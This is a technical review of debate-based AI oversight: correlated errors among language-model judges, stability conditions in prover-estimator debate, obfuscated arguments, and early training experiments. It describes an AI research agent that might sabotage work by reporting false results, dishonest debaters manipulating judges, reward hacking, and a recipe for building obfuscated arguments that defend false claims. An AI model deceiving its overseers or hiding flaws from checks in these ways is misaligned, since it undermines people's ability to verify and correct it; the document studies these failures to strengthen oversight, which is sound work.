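Statisticians summarize overlap between votes with the effective sample size, the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the actual ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies the formula to panels of language models. For *k* votes whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · φ).

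All *k* votes count if φ = 0, but they count as one if φ = 1, as in the example with the common table. For any positive φ, the effective number never exceeds 1/φ, so a billion votes with a correlation of 0.01 count as no more than 100 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of judges whose errors all have the same positive correlation.

The effective sample size describes how much the average vote varies, but it does not determine how often the majority is wrong. For a very large number of interchangeable votes, each wrong 1% of the time, the next table shows how often the majority can be wrong, at most, for each level of correlation between votes.

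| Correlation of errors φ | Effective votes, at most | Highest possible failure rate of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% |

Up to a correlation of about ½, the last column follows from Cantelli's inequality, a limit on how often a quantity can be far above its average. For votes that are wrong with probability *p*, the limit is

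φ*p*(1 − *p*) / (φ*p*(1 − *p*) + (½ − *p*)²).

The unreviewed note on correlated evidence uses the same inequality and concludes that a flaw affecting all the votes is the worst case. This is wrong, because a flaw that makes just over half the votes fail can affect 2% of cases while each vote is wrong only about 1% of the time. The note's main point still holds, because adding votes does not help in either case.

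A high correlation can also be harmless. If a flaw affects 2.5% of cases but makes only 40% of the votes fail, each vote is again wrong 1% of the time. The correlation is 0.39, which corresponds to at most 2.5 effective votes, but the majority is essentially never wrong. A designer therefore needs to know how many votes a shared flaw can make fail, as well as the average correlation.

### How far language models' errors coincide

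Asking several language models is one way to get several votes. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, and recent measurements show that they often make the same ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On a second set, with more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after the researchers accounted for company and design, so better models may not be more independent voters.

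Kohli measured how correlated errors affect a vote among models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The first five models alone were equivalent to 1.96, and adding more similar models could not raise the total above about 2.6.

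All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine agreed, they were right on only 90.9% of the items. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model at 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli gave them access to the correct answers.

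Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included items on which the human annotators disagreed. But grouping the items by how much the annotators disagreed explained only 7% of the gap. The panel also provided only two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot replies.

Models' errors are also correlated in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By Kohli's formula,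 their three forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting because an unexpected event surprises every forecaster, but earlier research on people typically found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3.

Voting can improve on the best individual judge despite correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed each individual judge. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Adding a model from another family therefore improves a panel more than adding another prompt for the same model.

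These studies measured models' answers, not the evidence that a prover would present in a debate. Drug trials from separate hospitals could be much more independent than the answers of nine language models. But if one prover writes all the tests or arguments, the figure for a single model family is probably the closer comparison.

Measuring the correlation requires comparing the votes with correct answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* uses a calibration set with trusted labels, but people turn to debate precisely when they have no such labels. The note on correlated evidence suggests auditing a prover's past debates and refusing to rely on its majorities if the estimated correlation is too high. The note's author concedes that a prover could build up a clean record before using evidence with a common flaw.

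## When no stable argument can be found

A prover can know the right answer and be able to answer every subclaim, yet still have no stable argument. This is true of a mathematician with a long proof and an engineer who correctly claims that a program has no bugs. Prover-estimator debate rejects their arguments along with false ones, unless the designer sets the stakes for a higher ρ and accepts a weaker training signal.

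### What an honest prover loses

Consider again the proof with 10 lemmas of 10 steps each, all correct and all necessary, in a debate with stakes set for ρ = 4. The rules let the estimator hear the prover's statement in each round before it gives its probabilities. An estimator that knows the proof is correct can use this to leave the honest prover with nothing:

1. It gives the conclusion a probability of 0, so the prover gets no initial reward.
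2. In round 2 it claims that exactly one of the ten lemmas is false, and gives each a probability of 0.9. This implies a probability of 0 for the conclusion, as before, so the round pays nothing.
3. In round 1 its answer depends on the prover. If the prover says "too low", the estimator claims that exactly one of the ten steps is wrong. The implied probability of the lemma falls from 0.9 to 0, and the prover loses 0.225. It can win back only 0.1 when a person confirms a step.
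4. If the prover says "about right" instead, the estimator admits that all ten steps are true. The round pays nothing, and round 0 has no error left to exploit.

The best result for the prover is zero. A wrong answer also earns zero on average against a suitable estimator, so training gives the prover no reason to answer this question correctly. An honest estimator would give the prover a reward of 0.0156, but training teaches the estimator to lie to avoid giving that reward. This example applies the July 2026 rules but does not appear in the paper.

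As before, stakes set for ρ = 10 would protect this prover, but they would also cut every honest prover's guaranteed reward to 0.001.

### How quickly the training signal shrinks

The reward gap is the difference in expected reward between answering correctly and answering wrongly. Theorem 6.1 guarantees a gap of about 1/ρ^(*d*+1). Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare their protocol with naive recursive debate, in which the opponent challenges a random subclaim at every level. If there is only one flaw, that opponent finds it once in *q*^*d* debates, so the gap is 1/*q*^*d*, which the researchers consider too small for efficient training.

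The same comparison lists the paper's own gap as 1/ρ^*d*, which is ρ times the gap the theorem guarantees. A designer can approach this larger gap by raising the initial reward, which only has to stay below the first stake, *r*^*d*. An initial reward of half that stake gives a gap of 1/(2ρ^*d*). But if ρ equals the width *q*, even a gap of 1/ρ^*d* is no better than the gap from random challenges.

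With the standard initial reward, the advantage over random challenges disappears well before that point. For 12 subclaims and two splits, the guaranteed gap exceeds 1/*q*^*d* only if the stakes are set for a ρ below about 5.2. A majority with 8 good pieces out of 12 meets this limit, but a bare majority, with a level of 7, does not. With four splits, the limit rises to about 7.3.

A small reward gap is also hard to detect because individual payoffs vary. Suppose a dishonest prover defends a false conclusion with 12 lemmas of 12 steps each, and neither debater knows which step is wrong. The prover says "too low" in every round, so it usually gains a little and occasionally loses almost 1. The last column of the table gives the number of debates needed for the standard error of the prover's average payoff to fall to the size of the reward gap.

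| Protocol, 12 subclaims and 2 splits | Reward gap | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate with random challenges | 0.0069 | 143 |
| Prover-estimator debate, stakes for ρ = 4 | 0.0156 | 48 |
| Prover-estimator debate, stakes for ρ = 7 | 0.0029 | about 1,000 |
| Prover-estimator debate, stakes for ρ = 12 | 0.00058 | about 22,000 |

Multiplying all the rewards by a constant would not help, because their variation would grow by the same factor. At ρ = 12 the protocol covers every provable argument, but the designer needs about 150 times as many debates as with random challenges. Prover-estimator debate is therefore a practical improvement only when honest provers have arguments well below the maximum level.

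### How a developer would notice

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a developer can recognize the problem from the prover's average reward. They write that if the debaters cannot split their arguments into well-supported subclaims that they can answer, the soundness theorem implies that this average will fall below a known threshold.

With two splits and stakes set for ρ = 4, the threshold is 0.0156, which is what an honest prover with stable arguments is guaranteed to get. The soundness bound implies that a prover averaging 0.0125 against a well-trained estimator must be right on nearly 80% of the questions.

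The inference is weaker in the other direction. When the prover's answers are correct and only its arguments are unstable, the average falls because the estimator learns to lie. Soundness does not force it down, since an honest estimator would still give the full reward of 0.0156. The average also falls if the prover gives wrong answers. For example, a prover averages 0.0109 if it is always right but gets no reward on the 30% of questions where its arguments are unstable. It averages the same if its arguments are stable but it answers 30% of the questions wrongly and gets no reward on those.

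To find the cause, a developer could use the linear program to compute the stability level of each split in finished debates from the prover's own answers. If many levels exceed the limit, instability is a likely explanation. The developer could also include some questions with known answers and check whether the prover gets them right. Both checks require more data than the average, which gives no information about any single question.

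### How much does the condition exclude?

The July 2026 paper defends the stability condition as a natural requirement for human judgments, which are often imprecise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be "fundamentally suspicious" of arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise subclaims. For example, if a person judges each of 100 necessary steps correctly 99% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, there is only a 37% chance that all 100 judgments are correct, so a conclusion that needs all of them is unreliable even when nobody is lying.

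This defence doesn't cover questions whose answers depend on precise details. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point to companies and governments that lost millions because of misplaced commas in laws and contracts. The argument that a contract contains no such mistake, like the argument that a program has no bugs, is far less stable than the argument that it contains one. A judge who distrusts delicate arguments will therefore find it harder to approve a sound contract than to reject a bad one.

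Beth Barnes raised a broader objection in June 2025, in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's overview. She praised the formal work, but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She also found the paper's title misleading and expected the authors to change it. Irving replied that he agreed. The July 2026 version of the paper keeps the title, though its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem. The overview leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

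Thomas Kwa then asked for an example of a claim without a stable argument, and Barnes pointed to arguments in which errors accumulate. She was right about the 2025 definition, which required errors to shrink, but the corrected definition doesn't exclude such arguments outright.

Errors still accumulate. A proof with 1,000 necessary steps now qualifies, but with three ten-way splits the honest prover is guaranteed only 0.0001 in reward. As with the ten-step proof and its obfuscated counterpart, better rules could not raise the reward gap much as long as a person checks only one step and neither debater can tell where a flaw would be.

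#### Barnes's original cases

Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, asked Barnes why she did not consider the result a bigger advance. He suggested that most people who know about obfuscated arguments had not realized that these arguments threaten only completeness, and should change their views significantly. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way. In their original post, she and Christiano had asked how to distinguish a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest obfuscated ones, and she did not think the new protocol solved the examples in that post.

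Barnes says that in the RSA-2048 example, the honest argument from a lemma and the dishonest argument about factors differ in size and in what the debaters understand. The debaters' mathematical concepts let them tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, so they would know which part of the honest argument contained a flaw if there were one. They have no such knowledge about the claims about factors.

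Prover-estimator debate does not use this difference. The stability level depends on how the subclaims combine, not on how easily the debaters could locate an error. A proof with 20 necessary steps has a level of 20 in a single split even if both debaters would immediately spot a mistake in any step. Barnes's verdict now needs a qualification, because under the corrected definition the honest debater can still earn a reward for this proof. With stakes set for ρ = 20, however, the guaranteed reward for one split is only 1/400.

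Barnes sees two broad ways the problem might be manageable. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because debaters usually have a compact, stable argument for whatever they know. Alternatively, someone may find a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where the flaw was if an argument had one. Such a protocol would let people trust some large, unstable arguments, but it would still miss anything a model knows but cannot justify in terms people understand.

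Prover-estimator debate relies on the hope that good arguments are common. Pfau also thought researchers should make it a priority to study whether they are. He expects language models to apply much of what they learn on checkable problems to looser questions, such as which experiment to run next. For him, the practical value of debate then depends on how much training it takes to make the answers to those looser questions more reliable. An unstable argument is therefore a problem even when the theorem covers it, because training on it takes so many debates.

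#### Stability, compactness and provability

Irving replied to Barnes that a useful argument must be stable, compact and provable. An argument is compact if it has few enough parts for a debate to reach the disputed one quickly. The ten-step proof is compact and provable but unstable. An argument with majority votes at every level is not compact. Irving gave the example of rewriting a problem as a polynomial, which can produce a stable argument that is not provable.

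Barnes had pointed out that stability and compactness trade off. Under the corrected definition, extra evidence provides less stability, so a prover that adds votes at every level can make its argument both larger and more sensitive.

Barnes mentioned unsupervised translation, which she credited to "Paul", as a counterexample to the hope that stable, compact arguments usually exist. In unsupervised translation, a model learns to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any examples of translated sentences. Her comment does not explain the difficulty, but one is that the model's evidence for the meaning of a word may be spread over millions of sentences. Each sentence supports the translation only slightly, and only if the model has understood the other words in it correctly. A compact argument could cite only a few of these sentences, so it would be weak. An argument that used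 all of them would be huge, its parts would depend on each other, and people who don't speak the language could not easily judge any of them.

Barnes thought such cases might be relatively rare, but nobody in the exchange estimated how rare. Irving said most later experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

### Having a computer check the precise parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that relevant problems fall into two classes. Some, such as mathematical proofs, depend precisely on every subclaim, while others, such as scientific conclusions from noisy data, do not. A future protocol could then require the debaters to prove all mathematical subclaims in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

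The effect on stability could be large. Suppose a claim needs both a 100-step proof and a majority of 12 studies, 8 of which hold. Its level as a single split is 104, because each proof step adds 1 and the studies together add 4. If a computer has checked the proof, the estimator's output can no longer reflect doubt about those 100 steps, so the level falls to 4.

This remains a suggestion, and it depends on how cleanly problems divide. The contract with the misplaced comma is as sensitive as a mathematical proof, but its meaning depends on how a court would read it, which no proof checker can decide. Whether a program works may depend on which version of a library the live system runs. Even in pure mathematics, a person or a further debate has to confirm that the formal statement in Lean matches the original claim.

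### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol, avoids obfuscation by not using recursion. As in the non-recursive protocol described earlier, the first debater writes out the whole argument and a person judges one disputed step. An honest opponent can find a mistake by working through the same steps, which takes about as much computing power as making the argument.

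The protocol prevents the false claim that RSA-2048 is prime, because a full search for factors would cover about 10^308 numbers and no debater could write it out. The honest debater only needs to write out a fast test and a proof that the test works. If people always give the same correct answer to the same question, this protocol needs no stability condition, and the honest debater always wins. In that case, a proof with 1,000 necessary steps is no harder to defend than an argument that rests on a majority of studies.

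The condition returns when human answers vary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on caffeine and learning, in which someone has to decide whether each study has a clear flaw. Different people may answer differently, so the debaters argue about probabilities:

1. For each step, the first debater states how likely a person is to answer yes, such as ¾ for the claim that a certain study is flawed.
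2. A random number turns this probability into a yes or a no, and the next steps build on that answer. Both debaters contribute to the random number, so neither can control it.
3. The opponent can stop the debate at any step and object to the stated probability.
4. The judge then puts that one question to many people. The first debater wins if the share who answer yes is close enough to the stated probability, and loses otherwise.

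A dishonest debater could shift every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect, and the shifts could add up to a false conclusion. The K-Lipschitz condition limits their combined effect. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K*ε. The judge then has to detect only shifts of about 1/*K*, which takes a number of human answers proportional to *K*². This takes less effort than checking all *T* steps only if *K* grows more slowly than √*T*.

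A proof that needs all of its *T* steps has *K* = *T*, so the judge would need more answers than there are steps. The constants are also large. With *K* = 1, the formula in the protocol asks for about 20 million human answers to the one disputed question. (The same researchers checked a version of the theorem in Lean, with different constants.)

*K* plays much the same role as ρ^*d*, the factor by which errors can grow over a whole debate, except that the 2023 model treats human answers as independent random draws. But the two conditions protect against different failures. In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover loses its reward if its argument is unstable, whereas in the 2023 protocol a false claim can win if the argument is too sensitive.

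Having to write everything down is a serious limitation for complex work. In the pull-request example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the coding system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every possible objection. If a model reaches its answer in a way that people cannot follow, nobody can write such an argument, and the 2023 paper leaves that case open.

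### Using a single prover and spot checks

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen et al., July 2026) removes the second debater, leaving a single prover to convince a verifier who checks only a few of the human judgments behind a conclusion. The paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no protocol of this kind can work for every computation. The reason is again instability. If a conclusion depends on every judgment being correct, the verifier has to check them all.

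Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human judgments are wrong. In their simplest protocol for this case, the prover lists all the judgments it relies on and sends a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from changing the list later. It then proves that the conclusion follows from the listed judgments. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and checks them with a person. If more than a fraction ε of the entries are wrong, the chance that the check misses all of them is at most about 14%. Otherwise, robustness guarantees that the conclusion is still correct.

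In the earlier example with three levels of 12 pieces, 8 of which hold each time, eight well-placed errors among the 1,728 smallest claims would flip the conclusion. The argument can therefore tolerate seven errors, or about 0.4%, and the verifier would need roughly 500 checks. An argument with one level and a wide margin tolerates a much larger share of errors and needs far fewer checks. If 800 of 1,200 studies support a claim that needs more than half, 199 errors leave the result unchanged, and 13 checks are enough.

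The formal definition is stricter than these examples because it requires robustness on every possible input. A plain majority rule does not qualify, since one judgment can decide a close case. Chen and colleagues rely on this robustness to rule out false claims. An honest prover can pass their check with a delicate argument, but a dishonest one could also pass by falsifying only the one judgment that decides the result. Prover-estimator debate instead rejects both kinds of argument.

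The paper suggests that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This is a form of voting, so it also fails when people make the same mistake. It is not yet known which real oversight tasks are robust enough.

For computations that are not robust, Chen and colleagues offer a protocol in which the verifier makes only one query to the source of answers. The source must behave like a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at any point. A database can be extended to such a polynomial. Extending human judgment is harder, because most of the points would not correspond to questions that a person could understand. This protocol and the ones for robust computations also assume that the verifier has a description of the computation, so they do not cover tasks that people don't know how to do.

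The table compares these methods for a proof with 1,000 necessary steps.

| Method | Human work | Main cost or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Prover-estimator debate, stakes for ρ = 10 | One step per debate | Honest reward of only 0.0001 |
| Proof in Lean | Confirming that the formal statement matches the claim | Every step must be mathematical |
| Doubly-efficient debate, people always agree | One step | The debater writes out all 1,000 steps |
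| Doubly-efficient debate, answers vary | More answers than there are steps | No saving, since *K* = 1,000 |
| Single prover with spot checks | More than 2,000 checks | No saving, since one error changes the result |

A designer who expects many delicate arguments should therefore first ask whether a computer could check them, and then whether a debater could write them out in full. If people's judgments are unreliable and an argument depends on all of them, none of these methods makes it easy to verify.

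### Stability in a safety case

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system will not cause unacceptable harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and keeps training it during use. The argument for safety has four parts: the agent has learned to play the debate game well, the game rewards correct answers, the agent does not drift while in use, and the setting can tolerate a few errors.

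Stability supports the second part. The sketch assumes that the full computation Irving described, in which people judge every branch, would usually give true answers. Training reaches only an approximate optimum, so the agent's answers match a slightly altered version of the full computation. The developer must therefore show that small changes in the probabilities do not change the outcome. The sketch lists this as a separate claim but leaves the evidence for it blank, because its authors were not yet sure how to support it.

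They add that stability may not be necessary for safety, since prover-estimator debate will "return no answer" to unstable questions. Under the published rules, however, the prover always answers yes or no, and its payoff in one debate is too noisy to show whether its argument was stable. A developer would need to add a rule for withholding answers, such as the explicit stability check in the protocol by Li and colleagues. Otherwise, the agent will still answer questions that training gave it no reason to answer correctly.

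Withholding answers is safe only if the work can stop while people find another way to decide. The sketch acknowledges that the protocol is not very useful if a large share of the relevant questions are unstable, and one of the questions it proposes probably is unstable. Before anyone uses a research paper written by the agent, a copy of the model has to debate questions such as "are there untrue claims in this paper?" If the paper is sound, the correct answer is no, and the argument for that answer depends on every claim being true. For a paper with 50 claims, a single split has a level of 50, and with matching stakes the honest prover is sure of only 1/2,500, so the check is weakest at approving good papers. The sketch also proposes asking whether the paper is informative, which may be easier because several independent results can support a yes.

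The sketch lists weaker requirements as an open problem. One idea is to aim for honesty instead of accuracy, and another is to turn an unstable computation into a stable one with nearly the same answers. The sketch predates the correction, when an argument was either stable or not. The corrected definition makes stability a matter of degree, so a developer could fill this gap by measuring the stability levels of the arguments that provers actually use, and the share of questions on which those levels stay within the limit set by the stakes.

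## What experiments have shown so far

Guan and Hou (2026) describe *When Debate Fails* as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with models trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. They could not reliably get small language models to produce arguments whose parts bear on the conclusion. A developer can measure the stability of a prover's arguments only if the arguments meet this condition.

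### Training small models to debate

The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Each debate starts from the claim that one of the options is correct. The prover and the estimator both start as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with about a billion parameters, and training then changes each copy separately. Two stronger commercial models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replace the human judge. They check each final claim several times and take a majority vote.

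Guan and Hou train the estimator with the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the correct answer (1 or 0). An estimator that gives a true claim 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.04, and one that answers 0.5 receives 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. The prover earns rewards for finding subclaims that the estimator misjudges and for splits that lead to correct answers. Training runs for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim in each. The estimator learns from every iteration and the prover from every fifth, so the estimator is updated more often, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise.

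Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one took four days to run 120 iterations.

In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

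### Which condition failed?

Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, rather than scale. Yet they also list small models and limited computing power among their limitations, as likely contributors. The prover in the main experiment was updated once every five iterations, so it changed at most 20 times. In their abstract, they describe models that converge to degenerate strategies, but this prover had barely changed and so had not converged. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether longer training would find the equilibrium that the theory predicts.

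Poor calibration is only part of the explanation. An estimator that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but because it knows so little, its average Brier score is 0.24, close to the 0.25 for constant answers of 0.5. Soundness can hold despite this ignorance if the prover knows no more than the estimator, but completeness requires the prover to answer its own subclaims correctly. A prover built from the same model probably could not do so, so provability failed before stability could matter.

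Guan and Hou's study did not measure stability. They list stable decompositions among the assumptions that failed, but their evidence is that subclaims drifted away from the claims above them, which is a failure of coherence. If the answers to the subclaims don't determine the answer to the claim, no rule connects them, so there is no stability level to compute. Guan and Hou also describe the judges' majority vote as a way to reflect the stability requirement. Repeated checks can make the judge's verdict steadier, but they don't change how much doubt about the subclaims carries over to the claims above them.

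The experiment predates the corrected rules. Guan and Hou published it on 23 June 2026, a month before the corrected paper, and relied on the 2025 version. The correction would probably not have changed their results, because their rewards differ from those in both versions:

| | Published protocol, July 2026 | Guan and Hou |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator's answer | Joint distribution over the subclaims | A probability for each subclaim |
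| Estimator's objective | Minimize the prover's reward | Minimize the Brier score |
| Prover's reward before the last round | Depends on whether the estimator contradicts itself | Comes from the judge's labels |
| Stakes | Grow each round by a factor set by ρ | No growing stakes described |

The labels may have caused a further problem. Guan and Hou describe using the verdict on the final claim to label the claims on the path above it as well. If one step in ten of an obfuscated argument is false, nine out of ten verdicts would then label the false conclusion as true. The published protocol avoids this by using the person's verdict only to score the estimator's last probability.

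Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute prover-estimator debate. They used shallow debates, did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws, and did not measure obfuscation. Their study shows that a designer cannot assume that splits will be coherent, and that rewarding the prover for the outcome did not produce coherent splits in a short training run.

### Evidence from other kinds of debate training

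Debate training has had more success on tasks with a checkable final answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that, in reinforcement learning with feedback from an AI judge (RLAIF), debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its feedback instead of doing the task well. The researchers chose a judge weaker than the model it supervised and told it to decide whether the final answer was correct. A judge that spots faulty reasoning may therefore still have to work out the answer itself. The experiment can show that debate improves feedback, but not that the arguments were stable, because the judge may not be relying on them at all.

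The same researchers think that debaters will learn to manipulate the judge unless the designer restricts them. They also caution that results may differ on tasks that involve value judgments or ambiguous answers, which are the tasks where people most need debate.

Li and colleagues mention a second success, the training of DeepSeekMath-V2, in which one model criticizes a mathematical proof and another criticizes the criticism. Proofs are among the least stable arguments, but this kind of training works only when the critic can locate the error. Good results on proofs are therefore evidence that models can find many errors, not that their arguments are stable.

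### Debates between people

The most direct evidence about obfuscation comes from older experiments with human debaters. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested whether debate could help non-experts get correct answers from experts. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that they used short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

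Early debates in free text missed this target even with capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject. The team responded with recursion, which forced the debaters to settle one narrow claim. The team also let debaters question earlier copies of their opponent, played by a teammate who had not seen the rest of the debate, so that the opponent could not later reinterpret an ambiguous statement.

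Under these rules, an argument counted as correct unless the opponent could show a flaw in it. This exposed the obfuscated arguments problem, because honest debaters who could not find the error could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. In the discussion of the results, one reader noticed that an honest debater had doubted every part of an argument about a ball on a string equally, as would anyone who knew only that the conclusion was false. In prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, the estimator normally responds this way.

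Barnes and Christiano believed that such arguments were possible for all the physics questions they had studied, and they described how to construct one. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater picks a related statement *A* that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, but finding out which requires determining whether *A* is true. The debater then defends each assertion by splitting it in the same way, using a new uncertain statement. After two rounds of splitting there are four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After five rounds there are 32 claims, and each is about 97% likely to be true.

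In 2025 Barnes was less sure that the recipe works for every claim. She wrote in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's overview that the recipe might fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

#### How stable were the honest arguments?

The honest arguments in these debates were fragile too. Barnes and Christiano published two examples, each with around 30 claims even with less than half of the argument filled in. The largest disagreement about any of the smallest claims was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

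Nobody had defined ρ at the time, but these numbers allow a rough estimate. If doubts of at most 0.04 about the steps were enough to deny the conclusion completely, errors grew by a factor of at least 25 across the whole argument. With two splits, each at ρ = 5, today's protocol would guarantee an honest prover a reward of only 1/125.

A theorem by Li and colleagues suggests why the team's target was so hard to reach with arguments like this. It applies to judges who can learn whether an argument is correct only by checking separate steps. For such a judge to be right at least 90% of the time, even with an honest debater's help, the number of checks must be at least 0.8 times the factor by which errors can grow. If errors can grow by a factor of 25, the judge needs at least 20 checks, which allows at most 30 seconds per check on average within the ten-minute limit.

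The experiments show that unstable honest arguments arise among capable people working on ordinary physics questions. Barnes and Christiano do not report how often honest debaters lost in this way, and the team had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. The two researchers were pessimistic and believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument small or robust enough to verify. They thought experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more situations than those where they can write out an argument that would make a layperson equally confident.

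Barnes later wondered whether the honest debaters should have used more independent lines of evidence. Under the corrected definition, this helps only if at least one of those lines is short. Suppose three derivations, with 25, 10 and 4 necessary steps, could each establish an answer. An estimator that rates the answer false must also treat all three derivations as containing a mistake. Its estimate for at least one of the four steps in the shortest derivation must therefore be off by at least 0.25, so the level is 4. If all three derivations had 25 steps, the level would still be 25, because the estimator could treat them as failing together. An honest debater would therefore gain more from one short derivation than from several long ones.

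### Choosing questions and a standard of success

Oversight experiments have to simulate a judge who knows less than the debaters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares two common ways to do this. Hiding information from the judge leaves the judge's reasoning intact. Using a weaker model as the judge may capture other parts of the gap between judge and debaters, but the model may reason so poorly that the training signal becomes very noisy. Guan and Hou's judges were much stronger than the debaters, the reverse of the usual situation.

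Jacob Pfau has proposed "proof advice" questions, such as whether a textbook uses theorem *Y* to prove theorem *X*. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. The dishonest debater may present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics doesn't settle the question. The debaters have to argue about which approach is natural or clear, much as researchers do when they choose what to try next.

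These questions have known answers, so an experimenter can count how often the honest debater wins. Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence would look like in this area, which makes the area a demanding test of whether stable arguments exist. A loss by the honest debater would not prove that they don't, because the debater might have missed a stable argument or the judge might have made a mistake.

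Irving also wants datasets that probe obfuscated arguments directly. An experimenter could build some with Barnes and Christiano's recipe, if the experimenter knows whether each uncertain statement is true and the debaters do not. The experimenter could then compare the prover's average reward for these arguments and for honest arguments of the same size and shape.

Barnes wants experiments to test whether debate gives the correct answer with very high reliability, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a small gain takes many debates, so each one has to be quick and shallow. For example, by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65% takes about 1,500 debates in each group. By contrast, 29 correct verdicts in a row are enough to reject, at the 5% level, the possibility that accuracy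 is below 90%. With only 29 debates to run, the experimenter can train the judges well and let each debate run long.

Her standard is also better suited to testing the stability assumption. Debate could raise average accuracy considerably and still fail on every question that lacks a stable argument. An experimenter who demands near-perfect accuracy will notice those failures if some of the questions have correct answers that are hard to argue for.

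### Testing sensitivity directly

The definition of ρ suggests a test that needs no debate training. An experimenter changes the probabilities of the subclaims and records how much the probability of the conclusion changes. The following version combines the definition with the linear program described earlier:

1. A model splits a claim into subclaims and gives an answer to each.
2. A judge decides whether the claim would be true for each possible combination of answers. Five subclaims have 32 combinations.
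3. The experimenter uses these decisions as the rule and solves the linear program to find the most damaging pattern of errors.
4. The experimenter draws combinations from that pattern, with each subclaim wrong at most 10% of the time, and records how often the conclusion changes. Dividing this frequency by 10% gives the stability level.

The test's result depends greatly on which errors are chosen. The next table shows the change in the conclusion divided by the change in the subclaims for three ways of running the test.

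| Argument | One subclaim at a time | All subclaims, independent errors | All subclaims, worst pattern (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof with 10 true steps | 1 | 6.5 | 10 |
| More than half of 12 pieces, 8 hold | 0 | 1.9 | 4 |
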